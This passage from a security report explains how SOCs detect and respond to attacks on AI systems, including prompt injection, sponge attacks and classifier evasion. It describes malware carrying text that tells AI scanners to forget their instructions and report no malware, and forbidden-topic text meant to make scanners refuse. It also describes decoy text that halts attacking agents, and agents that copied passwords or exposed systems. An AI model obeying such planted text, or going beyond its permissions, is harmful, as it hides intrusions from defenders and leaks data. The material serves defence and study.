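Attackers can also hide instructions for language models in the files that a SOC examines. In June 2025 somebody uploaded a malicious program named Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained a message telling any language model that read the code to forget its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the message in tests and continued their analysis. The program seemed unfinished, since it printed stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

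A package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, used a similar trick. It contained a sentence claiming that the code was legitimate and had passed testing. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads, but the downloads aren't evidence that the sentence fooled any scanner. Koi Security found the package because its scanner flagged the sentence.

In 2026 attackers tried to stop the analysis altogether. The Hacker News (2026) describes a campaign called Hades that placed 37 malicious files in 19 Python packages. According to the security company Socket, whose analysis appears in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the main malicious file began with a comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, but a language model reads them.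 Socket thought the text could make a badly designed scanner refuse to continue, though pattern matching and behavioural rules would still detect the malware.

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a related sample with several AI services:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every set-up tested | Blocked the analysis |
| Gemini through its programming interface | Blocked the analysis |
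| Gemini chatbot | Detected the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Detected the malware |

The result depended more on the safety filter around the model than on the model's ability to recognise malware. In some blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. A more capable model behind the same filter might therefore do no better. Cohen doesn't say how often he repeated each test, and providers can change their filters at any time. His results show that the trick stopped analysis on some commercial services, but not that any company installed the malware because of it.

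A refusal is dangerous only if the scanning software treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen recommends sending files that the AI refuses to analyse to conventional analysis, a sandbox (an isolated machine where the file can run safely) or a person. He also suggests treating text aimed at an AI analyst as a warning sign, since ordinary software has little reason to contain it. Attackers could presumably put similar text in a web request, so a triage assistant that refuses to answer should leave the alert open.

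### Decoys that stop an attacker's agent

Defenders can exploit the same safety filters when the intruder is an AI agent. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports an experiment with canaries, decoy resources such as fake passwords that raise an alert when someone reads them. Tracebit, which sells canaries, put text likely to trigger a model's safety filter into one of them. References to dangerous biology worked best on Western models. For Chinese models running on Chinese services, Tracebit used politically sensitive topics, written in Chinese.

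Agents built on five models tried to attack a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud platform, with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. They began with the access of a low-privileged user. Over 152 runs, some with the decoy and some without, the results were:

| Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with triggering text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
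| Agent also secured lasting access | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |

The strongest attacker, Claude Opus 4.8, gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, completing at least one attack path in 80% of runs without the decoy and 22% with it. Every successful attack in the decoy runs triggered an alert. The SOC may have little time to respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an earlier Tracebit test the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and ordinary canaries gave defenders a head start of about 8 minutes.

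The effect is large, but the company that reported it now offers these decoys to customers. The comparison also lacks a decoy with harmless text, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the triggering text and how much from the decoy itself. The researchers chose texts that had worked on agents in a smaller simulation and discarded most of the others, so the chosen texts may be less effective against models they didn't use.

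Tracebit didn't test OpenAI's models or models stripped of their safeguards. A criminal could switch to a stripped model, or program the agent to skip the decoy text and continue. The decoys are therefore most useful alongside ordinary canaries, which still raise an alert if the agent continues. A SOC that uses the decoys also has to keep their text away from its own agents, because it may also stop an agent that is investigating the alert.

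### Advising analysts and taking action

An assistant that only gives advice can mislead an analyst, but the analyst can still check the logs. An agent with permission to act can take away the analyst's chance to do so. The table compares four levels of permission.

| What the tool may do | What an injection could achieve | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise and recommend | Make an attack look harmless | An analyst who reads the original logs |
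| Close alerts | Remove an attack from the queue | Possibly nobody |
| Isolate machines or block addresses | Disconnect a healthy server | The people who use the server |
| Run any command | Give an attacker control of systems | Depends on what other monitoring exists |

Closing an alert may be more useful to an intruder than isolating a machine, even though it sounds less drastic, because nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert and the intruder can keep working. If a payroll server is disconnected, people soon complain and the IT team can reconnect it.

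Under Meta's Rule of Two, a SOC agent that isolates machines on its own has too many dangerous properties, because it reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive systems and can change them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent requests that planted misleading telemetry, and agents then compromised the IT systems they were managing. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without affecting normal performance.

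In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a SOC agent whose model picks an action from a short list, such as "block IP address" or "disable user", and supplies the target. Conventional software checks the target's format and inserts it into a prepared command. An injection can still influence which action and target the model chooses, but it can't introduce a new command.

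In a live test with 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions, and 36 of them were correct proposals to block an attacker's address. The other five were wrong. In four, the agent proposed blocking an address when the right response was to disable a stolen user account. In the fifth, it chose to stop a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected it. Every action needed a person's approval, and the researchers carried out none of them.

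The format check would not stop an injection that made the agent block the company's own mail server, because the server's address is valid. A list of machines that the agent must never act on would help, as would requiring approval for any important action.

Approval must also come from a source that the attacker can't write to. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage networks will act when the only authorisation is in untrusted text, such as a ticket or log. Conventional software can prevent this by checking for the approval in a separate system, so that a claim of approval in the text has no effect.

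Koutidis and colleagues also surrounded the model with a filter built from further language-model calls. The filter caught 94.5% of 200 adversarial log entries, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. However, the adversarial text came from collections of requests for forbidden content, not from attempts to hide an attack in a log, so the filter may do worse against the injections a SOC is likely to meet.

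The filter raised the median processing time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on one desktop-class machine. At that speed, checking about 1,000 alerts one after another would take four hours, which may be acceptable. Checking a million raw log entries a day would take about 164 such machines. A faster filter took 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the adversarial entries.

### What safeguards cost in analyst time

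Field provenance means recording where each piece of text came from and who could have written it. An assistant's interface could show the response code as the server's own record and the user agent as text from the visitor. If text in the user agent claims to come from a "SOC administrator", an analyst can see at once that the claim is worthless. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping this information visible on the analyst's screen, because tags in the prompt alone didn't stop the attacks. Most of the work is in classifying the fields of every log source during setup, though someone also has to update the list when a product changes.

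Pandey and Bhujang also suggest that the assistant should cite the fields that support any benign verdict. Software can then reject a verdict that rests only on text from an outsider. A verdict that cites the IT department's record of a planned change is stronger, as long as nobody has pasted outside text into the record. Requiring several citations isn't enough on its own. StateFence blocks high-risk actions unless the model cites at least two sources, but an attacker who can write to both a web log and a support ticket can supply both.

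Human review costs the most time. In the earlier example, 1,010 alerts a day at ten minutes each took about 21 eight-hour shifts. Suppose an assistant labels 800 of them benign, so that analysts fully investigate only the other 210. The SOC then has three options for the 800:

| Review of alerts labelled benign | Total shifts per day | Chance of reviewing a given hidden attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 0% |
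| Full review of a random 10% | 6.0 | 10% |
| Two-minute check of all 800 | 7.7 | 100% |

If attackers hid three real attacks a day among the 800 alerts, the random sample would include one of them about every three days. That might reveal that the assistant was failing, but too late for many victims. The two-minute check covers all 800 and takes only about a third of the original time. It works only if analysts look at the original fields and their provenance, since a manipulated summary would mislead them too. Analysts could also develop alert fatigue, since almost all of the alerts are harmless.

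A SOC can save some of this time by reviewing the assistant's decisions most closely where a mistake would do the most harm. The assistant could raise an alert's priority on its own but need a person's agreement to lower the priority of a severe one. Analysts could check every closed alert that involves an administrator's account or a critical server, and sample the rest. An attacker could still hide an intrusion among the low-priority alerts, or waste analysts' time by getting the assistant to raise the priority of harmless ones.

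## What a SOC can detect and how it can respond

Analysts can check an AI system's decisions only if somebody has kept the evidence. Most companies log web requests, logins and network connections, but these records rarely show what input a model received before it acted. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data. In the network logs, this looks like any other successful request.

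### What ordinary logs show and what they miss

| Attack | What ordinary telemetry shows | What it misses | Extra records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | Slow responses, busy processors, a higher bill | Which request caused the work and whether the task needed it | Input, reasoning and answer tokens per request; time per stage; number of tool calls; retrieved sources |
| Evasion | The classifier's verdict, and perhaps later signs of harm | That the verdict was wrong | The input itself, the score, the threshold and the model version |
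| Prompt injection | Connections and file access under the agent's or user's account | The text that led to those actions | Prompts, outputs, retrieved sources, tool calls with their arguments, and the agent's permissions at the time |

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, includes most of these records in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework recommends watching for unusual token counts and sudden changes in response time. For sponge attacks, the system should record reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens, and processing time separately from time in the queue.

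The Coalition also suggests that unusually high confidence on a manipulated input could reveal an evasion attack. This is hard to use as an alarm, because ordinary harmless files are also classified as harmless with high confidence. A sequence of scores is more informative. If someone submits 40 versions of nearly the same file and the scores drift towards the threshold, they are probably searching for a version that passes. The SOC won't see this if the attacker searches on their own copy of the product.

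A scenario from Microsoft (2026) shows why a SOC needs a record of the prompt to investigate prompt injection. A finance analyst clicks an emailed link to a reputable news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. An attacker has added a # symbol to the end of the link, followed by an instruction to make the summary highly negative. Browsers don't send that part of a link to the website, so neither the site's logs nor the company's network logs contain it, but the AI tool copies the whole link into the prompt. Because the article is genuine and the analyst has done nothing unsafe, the SOC could trace the bias only through the prompt log or the original email.

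Separate log entries aren't enough for agents, because an agent may read a document, call a search tool and start a second agent, with each step recorded in a different log. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, which gives every step of a task the same identifier so that an investigator can put the steps back in order. The log should also record whether a person or an agent took each action, since many agents work under their user's account.

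### The cost of keeping prompts

Storage is usually the smaller problem. A million prompts a day, at 2,000 tokens each and about 4 bytes per token, take up 8 gigabytes a day, or 720 gigabytes over 90 days. SIEM vendors often charge by the volume of data the SIEM takes in, so a SOC can send it only the token counts, scores and identifiers, and keep the text in cheaper storage.

Agents can multiply the volume of saved text because the model rereads earlier text in every round. The agent in the earlier example read 1,325,000 tokens over 50 rounds, so saving every input in full would take about 5.3 megabytes per task. Saving each piece of text once, with a record of which rounds used it, would take about 0.2 megabytes.

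Privacy is harder to manage because people put medical details, contracts and passwords into prompts. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating the logs as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access controls, a limit on how long they are kept, and masking where possible. But masking can destroy evidence. If the software replaces every account number with the same word, investigators can't tell whose details leaked. Replacing each number with its own code, and keeping the key to those codes somewhere safer, avoids this but takes more work.

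Keeping logs for only a short time reduces the harm if they are stolen but limits what investigators can find. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company discovering that attackers have been exploiting its assistant for three weeks. If the company deletes prompts after 14 days, it has lost those from the first week, including the text that started the attack. It could keep full text for a short time and keep hashes of retrieved documents, tool calls and destinations for longer. The hashes would still show which sessions read a known malicious document.

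### Why most alerts from a good detector are false

Suppose a company's AI systems receive 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 95% of the malicious prompts, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of prompts that are malicious, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The detector raises 95 true alerts and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of the alerts are real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 210 eight-hour shifts a day.

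Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught all 100 malicious prompts, 99% of the alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco (2025) note in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* that operators have to run such detectors at very low false-positive rates, which reduces the share of attacks they catch.

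The SOC can instead require a second signal. Suppose 80% of the malicious prompts lead to an unusual tool call, such as an upload to an address the agent has never used, but only 0.5% of harmless prompts do. Alerting on unusual tool calls alone would raise about 5,000 false alerts a day. The table shows the results when an alert requires both signals.

| Rule | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Shifts per day |
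|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 210 |
| Both signals, if they are independent | 76 | 50 | 60% | 2.6 |
| Both signals, if their false alarms overlap | 76 | 500 | 13% | 12 |

The last row assumes that harmless prompts the detector flags are ten times as likely as other harmless prompts to lead to an unusual tool call. This could easily happen when a developer asks a coding agent to test a security flaw, since the prompt may look suspicious and the agent may then run unusual commands. A SOC therefore has to measure how often harmless prompts trigger both signals in its own traffic before it relies on the combined rule.

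The combined rule also misses 24 of the 100 malicious prompts, compared with 5 for the detector alone. Some of the missed attacks will have failed and need no urgent response. Others may do harm without a tool call, as in EchoLeak, where the data left when the software displayed the answer. The SOC could log detector alerts that do not meet the combined rule without sending them to analysts, then search them when investigating an incident.

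OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) recommends alerts that combine several signals, and gives sample rules for a SIEM. One rule raises an alert when prompts from a single internet address fail more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. Many of the successful automated attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests needed fewer than 50 queries, so they would not trigger this rule. An indirect injection may need only one email. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest a more specific sign of a direct attack, a burst of refusals followed by a request that succeeds.

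### What 16.9 million alerts show

The largest recent count of AI-related alerts comes from Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, describes Intezer's review of about 16.9 million alerts from its customers' SOCs. It came out on 25 August 2026, and The Hacker News republished it on 12 September. About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, were AI-related. Fishbein sorts them into three groups:

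| Group | Share of AI-related alerts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity that set off a detection rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Genuine exposure: unsafe use without a known compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

Most of the alerts came from employees' ordinary use of AI, especially developers running coding agents. These agents open command-line programs, read stored passwords and download software, as many intruders do. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application triggered a ransomware rule at several companies. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all the "critical" verdicts because a coding agent was setting up a developer's tools.

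None of the confirmed attacks was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. The attacks Fishbein describes were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, such as a fake invitation to an OpenAI event. The figures therefore do not measure attacks on AI models. They also do not show how many such attacks the SOCs missed, because an injection that only changed a chatbot's answer would probably not have triggered any of these rules.

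The exposures may deserve more attention than their share suggests. Many came from agents set to act without asking permission. In others, an agent opened a tunnel from a company computer to the public internet, or copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file to find one of them. No attacker was involved, but a successful injection into such an agent could do far more damage.

AI-related alerts grew by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. Fishbein also reports an 18-fold rise in six months, without explaining the difference. Either figure supports her advice to adjust the old rules that ordinary agent work triggers. Intezer benefits commercially from the message that SOCs are flooded with false alerts, and no outsider has checked its classifications. Its system automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and sent only 5.4% to a person, so any attack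 it misjudged may have been counted as noise.

Fishbein also suggests running agents in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine. This limits what an agent can reach and helps analysts tell its actions from its user's. Before agents, unexplained activity under an employee's account often meant an intruder had taken over the account. Now the analyst first has to check whether the employee's agent caused the activity.

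### An agent reads a poisoned document

Suppose a company's purchasing agent compares quotes from suppliers. It can search shared files and upload documents to suppliers' websites. One quote, a PDF, contains hidden instructions. The agent reads it, searches for customers' bank details and uploads them to an unfamiliar address. The SIEM raises an alert because the prompt detector flagged the PDF and the agent then made an unusual tool call. The SOC's response could go as follows:

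1. **Triage.** The analyst follows the task from the employee's request to the upload. The employee asked for a comparison of three quotes, which gave the agent no reason to open bank details. OWASP's guide scores incidents from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact and uses the highest score. The leak therefore makes this incident critical, although the agent still works normally.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The analyst cancels the agent's access keys and ends its sessions, including those of any agents it started. Changing the employee's password may achieve nothing if the agent has its own account.
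3. **Block outbound traffic.** The firewall blocks the address, and the analyst disables the upload tool in case the hidden text names a second address. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the company's firewall can't stop it, and the analyst has to disconnect it from the company's data.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** The analyst saves the PDF, the full context, the system prompt, the tool calls and results, the agent's stored notes, and the exact model version and settings.
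5. **Find other affected sessions.** The SOC searches the logs for the PDF's hash, its sender and the upload address. It also checks whether the agent saved any of the hidden text in its notes, since these could carry the instructions into later tasks.
6. **Recover.** The IT team removes the PDF from shared storage and from the index the agent searches, deletes contaminated notes and replaces any passwords that the agent could read. The agent gets its tools back one at a time, starting with those that can't change or send anything.

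Steps 2 and 4 can conflict. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment, but the agent could upload more files while the analyst copies its memory. If the system already sends every prompt and tool call to storage that the agent can't alter, the analyst can cut the agent off at once and lose little evidence. Pausing the agent preserves more evidence than shutting it down, because a shutdown may erase the context of the current task.

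The company also needs to know what the attacker could have reached, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend listing the documents the session could retrieve, the tools it could call and the systems that trusted its output. The upload log may show only one file, but the agent could have put other data into a search query or a support ticket. AWS also advises investigators to check whether anyone changed the application's data stores, deleted its AI logs or removed its guardrails (the filters and rules around the model).

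Shutting down the whole system is sometimes the safest choice, but it may stop the company's purchasing. Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to be able to remove an agent's access to one data source within minutes, without reinstalling the application, and recommend practising this before an incident.

### Why re-running the prompt may not reproduce the attack

Investigators of a conventional attack can often run the malicious file in a sandbox and watch it do the same thing again. A language model may respond differently to identical text, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. The provider may also have updated the model, or a web page the agent read may have changed. If a PDF contains an injection that works 20% of the time, the injection would fail in all of ten re-runs with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so ten harmless results wouldn't show that the PDF is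 safe.

For this reason, Meghnagi and colleagues advise investigators to reconstruct events from the logs instead of re-running them. Re-runs are still useful for estimating how often the injection succeeds, provided the team uses the same model version and fake tools that can't send anything. A commercial model may refuse to analyse the hostile text, as some did with malware in Cohen's tests, so Meghnagi and colleagues suggest keeping an open model in an isolated environment.

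There may also be no patch, because no known update completely stops a language model from following instructions in the data it reads. Engineers can fix faulty software around the model, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. The company can also reduce the agent's permissions, change its system prompt, add a filter, retrain the model or switch to another version. Reducing permissions is the most dependable option here, because the agent can't leak bank details it has no access to.

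Any of these changes can affect the agent's ordinary work, so the team has to re-run ordinary tasks as well as the attack. A stricter filter, for example, might reject legitimate quotes that contain phrases such as "disregard our previous offer". If the attack fails in all 300 independent runs, its success rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs). That result applies only to the text the team tested, and the attacker can write another version.

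### How the response differs for a sponge attack

In a sponge attack, the analyst first has to find out who or what is causing the extra work. If a stolen key is responsible, the analyst revokes it. If many users' requests have become expensive at once, the analyst should check whether they retrieved the same document. If they did, the analyst contains the attack by stopping the running jobs and any automatic retries, removing the document and temporarily lowering the work budget.

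OWASP's sample SIEM rule for excessive resource use triggers when abnormal processor use coincides with unusual outbound traffic. That combination fits an intruder who is stealing data while running their own programs. The rule would miss most of the sponge attacks described earlier, which send nothing to an unfamiliar address. A better second signal is work out of proportion to the task, such as 15,000 reasoning tokens for a question about opening hours.

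After a sponge attack, the SOC should keep the prompt, the retrieved text, the token counts and the time spent at each stage. The investigator can learn more by re-running the request than after a prompt injection, because average token use can be compared with and without the suspicious text. Recovery usually takes less work, since there may be no leaked data or altered files, but the queue still has to clear and the company may want to dispute the bill.

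### How the response differs for an evaded classifier

The SOC usually learns of an evasion from something other than the classifier. For example, the EDR software may detect a program stealing passwords an hour after the malware classifier classified it as safe. The analyst then contains the incident like any other malware infection. Disabling the classifier would make things worse, because it still catches other malicious files.

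Re-running works much better for a classifier with fixed parameters, because it normally gives the same file the same score. Investigators can reproduce the mistake if they kept the file and the model version. They can then remove parts of the file, such as content added at the end, to see which part lowered the score. If the product runs on the vendor's servers and changes daily, they may need the vendor to run an older version.

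The SOC next searches for other files that contain the same added content or behave in the same way, because a search for the original file's hash would miss altered copies. When the vendor supplies a new model, the SOC can use it to rescan files that the old one passed.

Unlike a prompt injection, an evasion can have a quick partial fix. The SOC can block the known file at once, while the vendor adds a rule for the trick and later retrains the model. Lowering the threshold instead would add false alerts. The SOC also has to confirm that the cause was an attack rather than drift. A harmless-looking file altered to lower its score suggests evasion, while a gradual rise in errors across many unrelated files suggests drift.

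### How useful is the published guidance?

In September 2026, specialists from SANS, a security training institute, and AWS, Amazon's cloud company, published guidance on securing agents, which Help Net Security summarises in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. The guidance tells companies to log their riskiest agents first and to collect at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting detection rules. This is sensible for the purchasing agent, since nobody can recognise an unusual upload without knowing what normal uploads look like. But as Help Net Security points out, the riskiest agents keep running during that period.

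A baseline can also be wrong. If an attacker is already active, as in the three-week example, the software treats the attacker's behaviour as normal. A baseline built from one month may miss end-of-quarter work, and it may become outdated when a new model version changes how the agent uses its tools. Fixed rules, such as one that raises an alert whenever the purchasing agent opens a payroll file, can cover some of this gap from the first day.

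When an incident occurs, the guidance recommends acting on four layers at once:

- Revoke credentials and suspend sessions.
- Block outbound traffic.
- Disable tools and freeze the agent's state.
- Restrict access to data and record more detail.

The guidance also recommends "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. An agent can read and upload a file in seconds, so waiting for an analyst may be too slow. Whether a circuit breaker is practical depends on its false-positive rate. In the earlier example, one triggered by the prompt detector alone would wrongly suspend agents about 10,000 times a day, compared with 50 times if it required both signals. An attacker who learned the threshold could also make agents cross it to take the service offline.

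The strongest recommendation is to block every tool call that a written policy doesn't allow. This works during the first 30 days and doesn't depend on detecting the injection. The policy still has to be narrow, because it must let the purchasing agent upload some documents, and an attacker may find a harmful use for a permitted call.

CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and weaknesses. The playbook is useful once the SOC understands an attack, but it isn't a guide to containing one.

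OWASP's guide is a better starting point for analysts, partly because they can use it without deep knowledge of generative AI. It covers detection through recovery, and many of its response steps have the same names as mitigations in MITRE ATLAS, such as restricting the number of queries and verifying model files. ATLAS gives teams a shared vocabulary for these measures, but most of them are ways to prevent attacks rather than steps for an analyst to take in the first ten minutes. The OWASP guide's steps for removing the cause of an attack include cleaning training data, signing code and replacing exposed keys, but not deleting a poisoned document from the collection an agent searches, which is essential in the purchasing example.

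The Coalition for Secure AI goes further, recommending quarantining the source for systems that retrieve documents and disabling tools for agents. But its sample playbook for prompt injection is less complete than its general advice. When the injection arrives in retrieved content, the playbook's steps are to filter the document, alert the SOC and log the incident. It has no step for revoking credentials or blocking outbound traffic, so a company that automated it unchanged could leave the purchasing agent connected to the attacker.

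A SOC could combine the Coalition's list of log fields, OWASP's method for scoring severity and the four layers from SANS and AWS. None of these documents reports a controlled test of whether teams that follow it contain incidents faster, so each SOC has to test this itself, for example by planting a harmless injection in a test document and timing how long analysts take to find every session that read it.

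### Updating detectors quickly

Swanda and colleagues argue that AI detectors, like antivirus products, will always have gaps, so the speed of updates matters more than having the best detector on any one day. Cisco's software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports every night. It gives each reported attack a priority from 0 to 5:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

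*T* rates the importance of the attack technique, *M* the importance of the affected models, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* how easy the attack is to carry out. An attack with *T* = 5, *M* = 4, *S* = 5 and *E* = 4 scores about 4.7. The same attack scores 3.3 if its source has *S* = 1. Swanda and colleagues give papers without peer review a lower credibility score, which keeps theoretical attacks from filling the analysts' queue, but a practical new attack may have to wait because it first appeared in such a paper.

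For urgent threats, an analyst writes a signature in YARA, a tool originally designed to recognise malware by patterns in its text or bytes. The team tests the signature on stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones, then releases it without retraining the model. Meanwhile, other software generates many variations of the attack as training data, so the next version of the model can recognise reworded attempts.

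Testing matters because even rare errors add up. If a signature flags none of 100,000 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.003%, by the same rule of 3 divided by the number of tests. At a million prompts a day, that signature could still raise up to 30 false alerts daily, and ten like it could raise up to 300.

A retrained model needs more caution, because it may start to block prompts that the old one accepted. Cisco first runs the new version in "shadow" mode, where it scores real traffic without blocking anything, and keeps the old version ready in case the new one causes problems. Shadow mode reveals extra false alerts fairly quickly, since harmless prompts are plentiful. With only 100 attacks in a million prompts, it takes much longer to show whether the new model catches more attacks, so the team also needs a separate set of known attacks, including some that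 the model wasn't trained on.

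## Do security teams need specialist expertise?

A SOC can hire someone who knows how attackers manipulate AI models, train the analysts it already has, or call on people elsewhere. The case for specialists rests on three premises:

1. Attacks on AI systems threaten the organisation materially.
2. Recognising or handling them takes knowledge that SOC analysts usually lack.
3. Suppliers, developers and general security controls can't fill that gap.

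In this argument, a specialist is someone who understands both how models fail under attack and how to investigate an incident. If any of the three premises is false for an organisation, the organisation can probably spend the salary better elsewhere. Even if all three are true, they only show that the organisation needs access to a specialist, who could work in another department or another company.

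### Is the threat large enough?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks work on products in everyday use, including Cylance's antivirus software, Gmail's attachment scanning and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Confirmed harm is much rarer. Intezer reviewed SOC alerts and confirmed no attack through an organisation's own agent, and EchoLeak had no known victims when it was disclosed.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists, whether they had experienced a circumvention of an AI system. They recruited them through their own contacts and online communities. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions told a different story:

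| What the person described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that they were deliberate. The clearest attack was a poisoning case in which workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels.

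The main objection to these low numbers is that companies rarely look for attacks. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. None monitored their models for attacks. The paper also cites examples of real attackers, including criminals who got past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers.

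Other published lists exaggerate the threat. An article from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, describes a 2024 campaign against the email-security company Proofpoint as an evasion attack. The campaign sent about 3 million forged emails a day through Proofpoint's servers. But by the article's own account, the attackers exploited a misconfiguration, which an ordinary administrator could fix.

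A specialist pays for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a serious incident by at least *c*/*L*, where *c* is the specialist's yearly cost and *L* is the cost of an incident. For a bank that would lose $5 million in an incident, a specialist who costs $200,000 a year has to reduce that chance by at least 4 percentage points. A small firm that would lose $100,000 couldn't recover the same cost even if the specialist prevented one incident every year.

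Nobody has good data on the probabilities, so the first premise is hard to defend for organisations in general. It is much more plausible for a bank whose models approve payments, because criminals already have a reason to attack those models, or for a company whose agents can read and send confidential files.

### Which tasks need a specialist?

The evidence that security staff lack the relevant knowledge is fairly old. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Sometimes these were the same person. Eighteen of the organisations were large and ten were cybersecurity companies, so the sample should have been better prepared than most. Only five organisations reported working knowledge of attacks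 on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones.

Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries could already withstand such attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because analysts expect large companies such as Google to test the software they release.

The people who built models often knew little about attacks on them either. Nearly half of those whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defence. Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial certification in the subject. Training has improved since then, and the SANS Institute (2026) now has a course on penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) for AI systems.

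An analyst can lack this knowledge and still handle many incidents, because the tasks differ in how much they require:

| Task | What a trained generalist could do | When a specialist or developer is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hijacked agent | Revoke its keys, block its traffic and save the logs | Rarely |
| Set a token limit | Measure normal use for each task and choose a percentile | When legitimate tasks vary widely in length |
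| Estimate how often an injection works | Re-run it many times with fake tools | When the injection adapts to the model's responses |
| Decide whether a missed detection was drift or evasion | Check who and what the errors affect | When the altered input has no obvious signs |
| Test a defence adaptively | Run published attack tools | To design attacks for that defence and interpret failures |
| Retrain or replace a model | Report examples of errors | Always |

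Suppose a bank's fraud model normally misses 20% of fraudulent payments, and the figure rises to 26% in a week. An analyst can break the errors down by region, amount and type of account. If errors have risen across all of these groups at the start of the holiday season, drift is the more likely cause. If almost all of the extra errors are payments just below $500 from new accounts, someone may have found a weakness in the model. But it takes someone who knows the model to find out which features the criminals exploited and whether retraining would help.

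Even insiders can struggle to tell an attack from a fault. One participant in Grosse and colleagues' survey described a malware detector that got worse after retraining, much as it would after a poisoning attack. The cause, which nobody could have discovered from the SOC's alerts alone, was a badly configured filter that had let one common family of malware dominate the training data.

The need for a specialist is clearest in adaptive testing, because a generalist who sees a standard attack fail can't easily tell whether the defence is good or the attack is bad. Ordinary security experience still helps, as it did in the phishing-evasion contest. An organisation needs these tests mainly before it deploys a system and after major changes, so the SOC doesn't need a permanent specialist to run them.

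IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC*, by Suman Madugula, makes the most forceful case for the second premise. Madugula argues that a traditional SOC lacks a way of thinking about attacks on AI, telemetry that separates an attack from drift, and the authority to intervene in a model, and that data scientists therefore treat attacks as engineering faults. IBM sells security products, and the article gives no figures on how often this happens.

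Two of these three problems, incomplete logs and the analysts' lack of authority, aren't gaps in knowledge, so a specialist who faced them would do little better. IBM wants analysts to learn about attacks on AI and data scientists to take part in incident response, and doesn't propose a separate department.

### Can suppliers and ordinary controls do the job?

A company that rents a hosted model can't see the model's parameters, often can't see its full reasoning, and can't retrain or patch it. The supplier therefore has to do much of the most technical work, even if the company has its own specialist. When researchers reported EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

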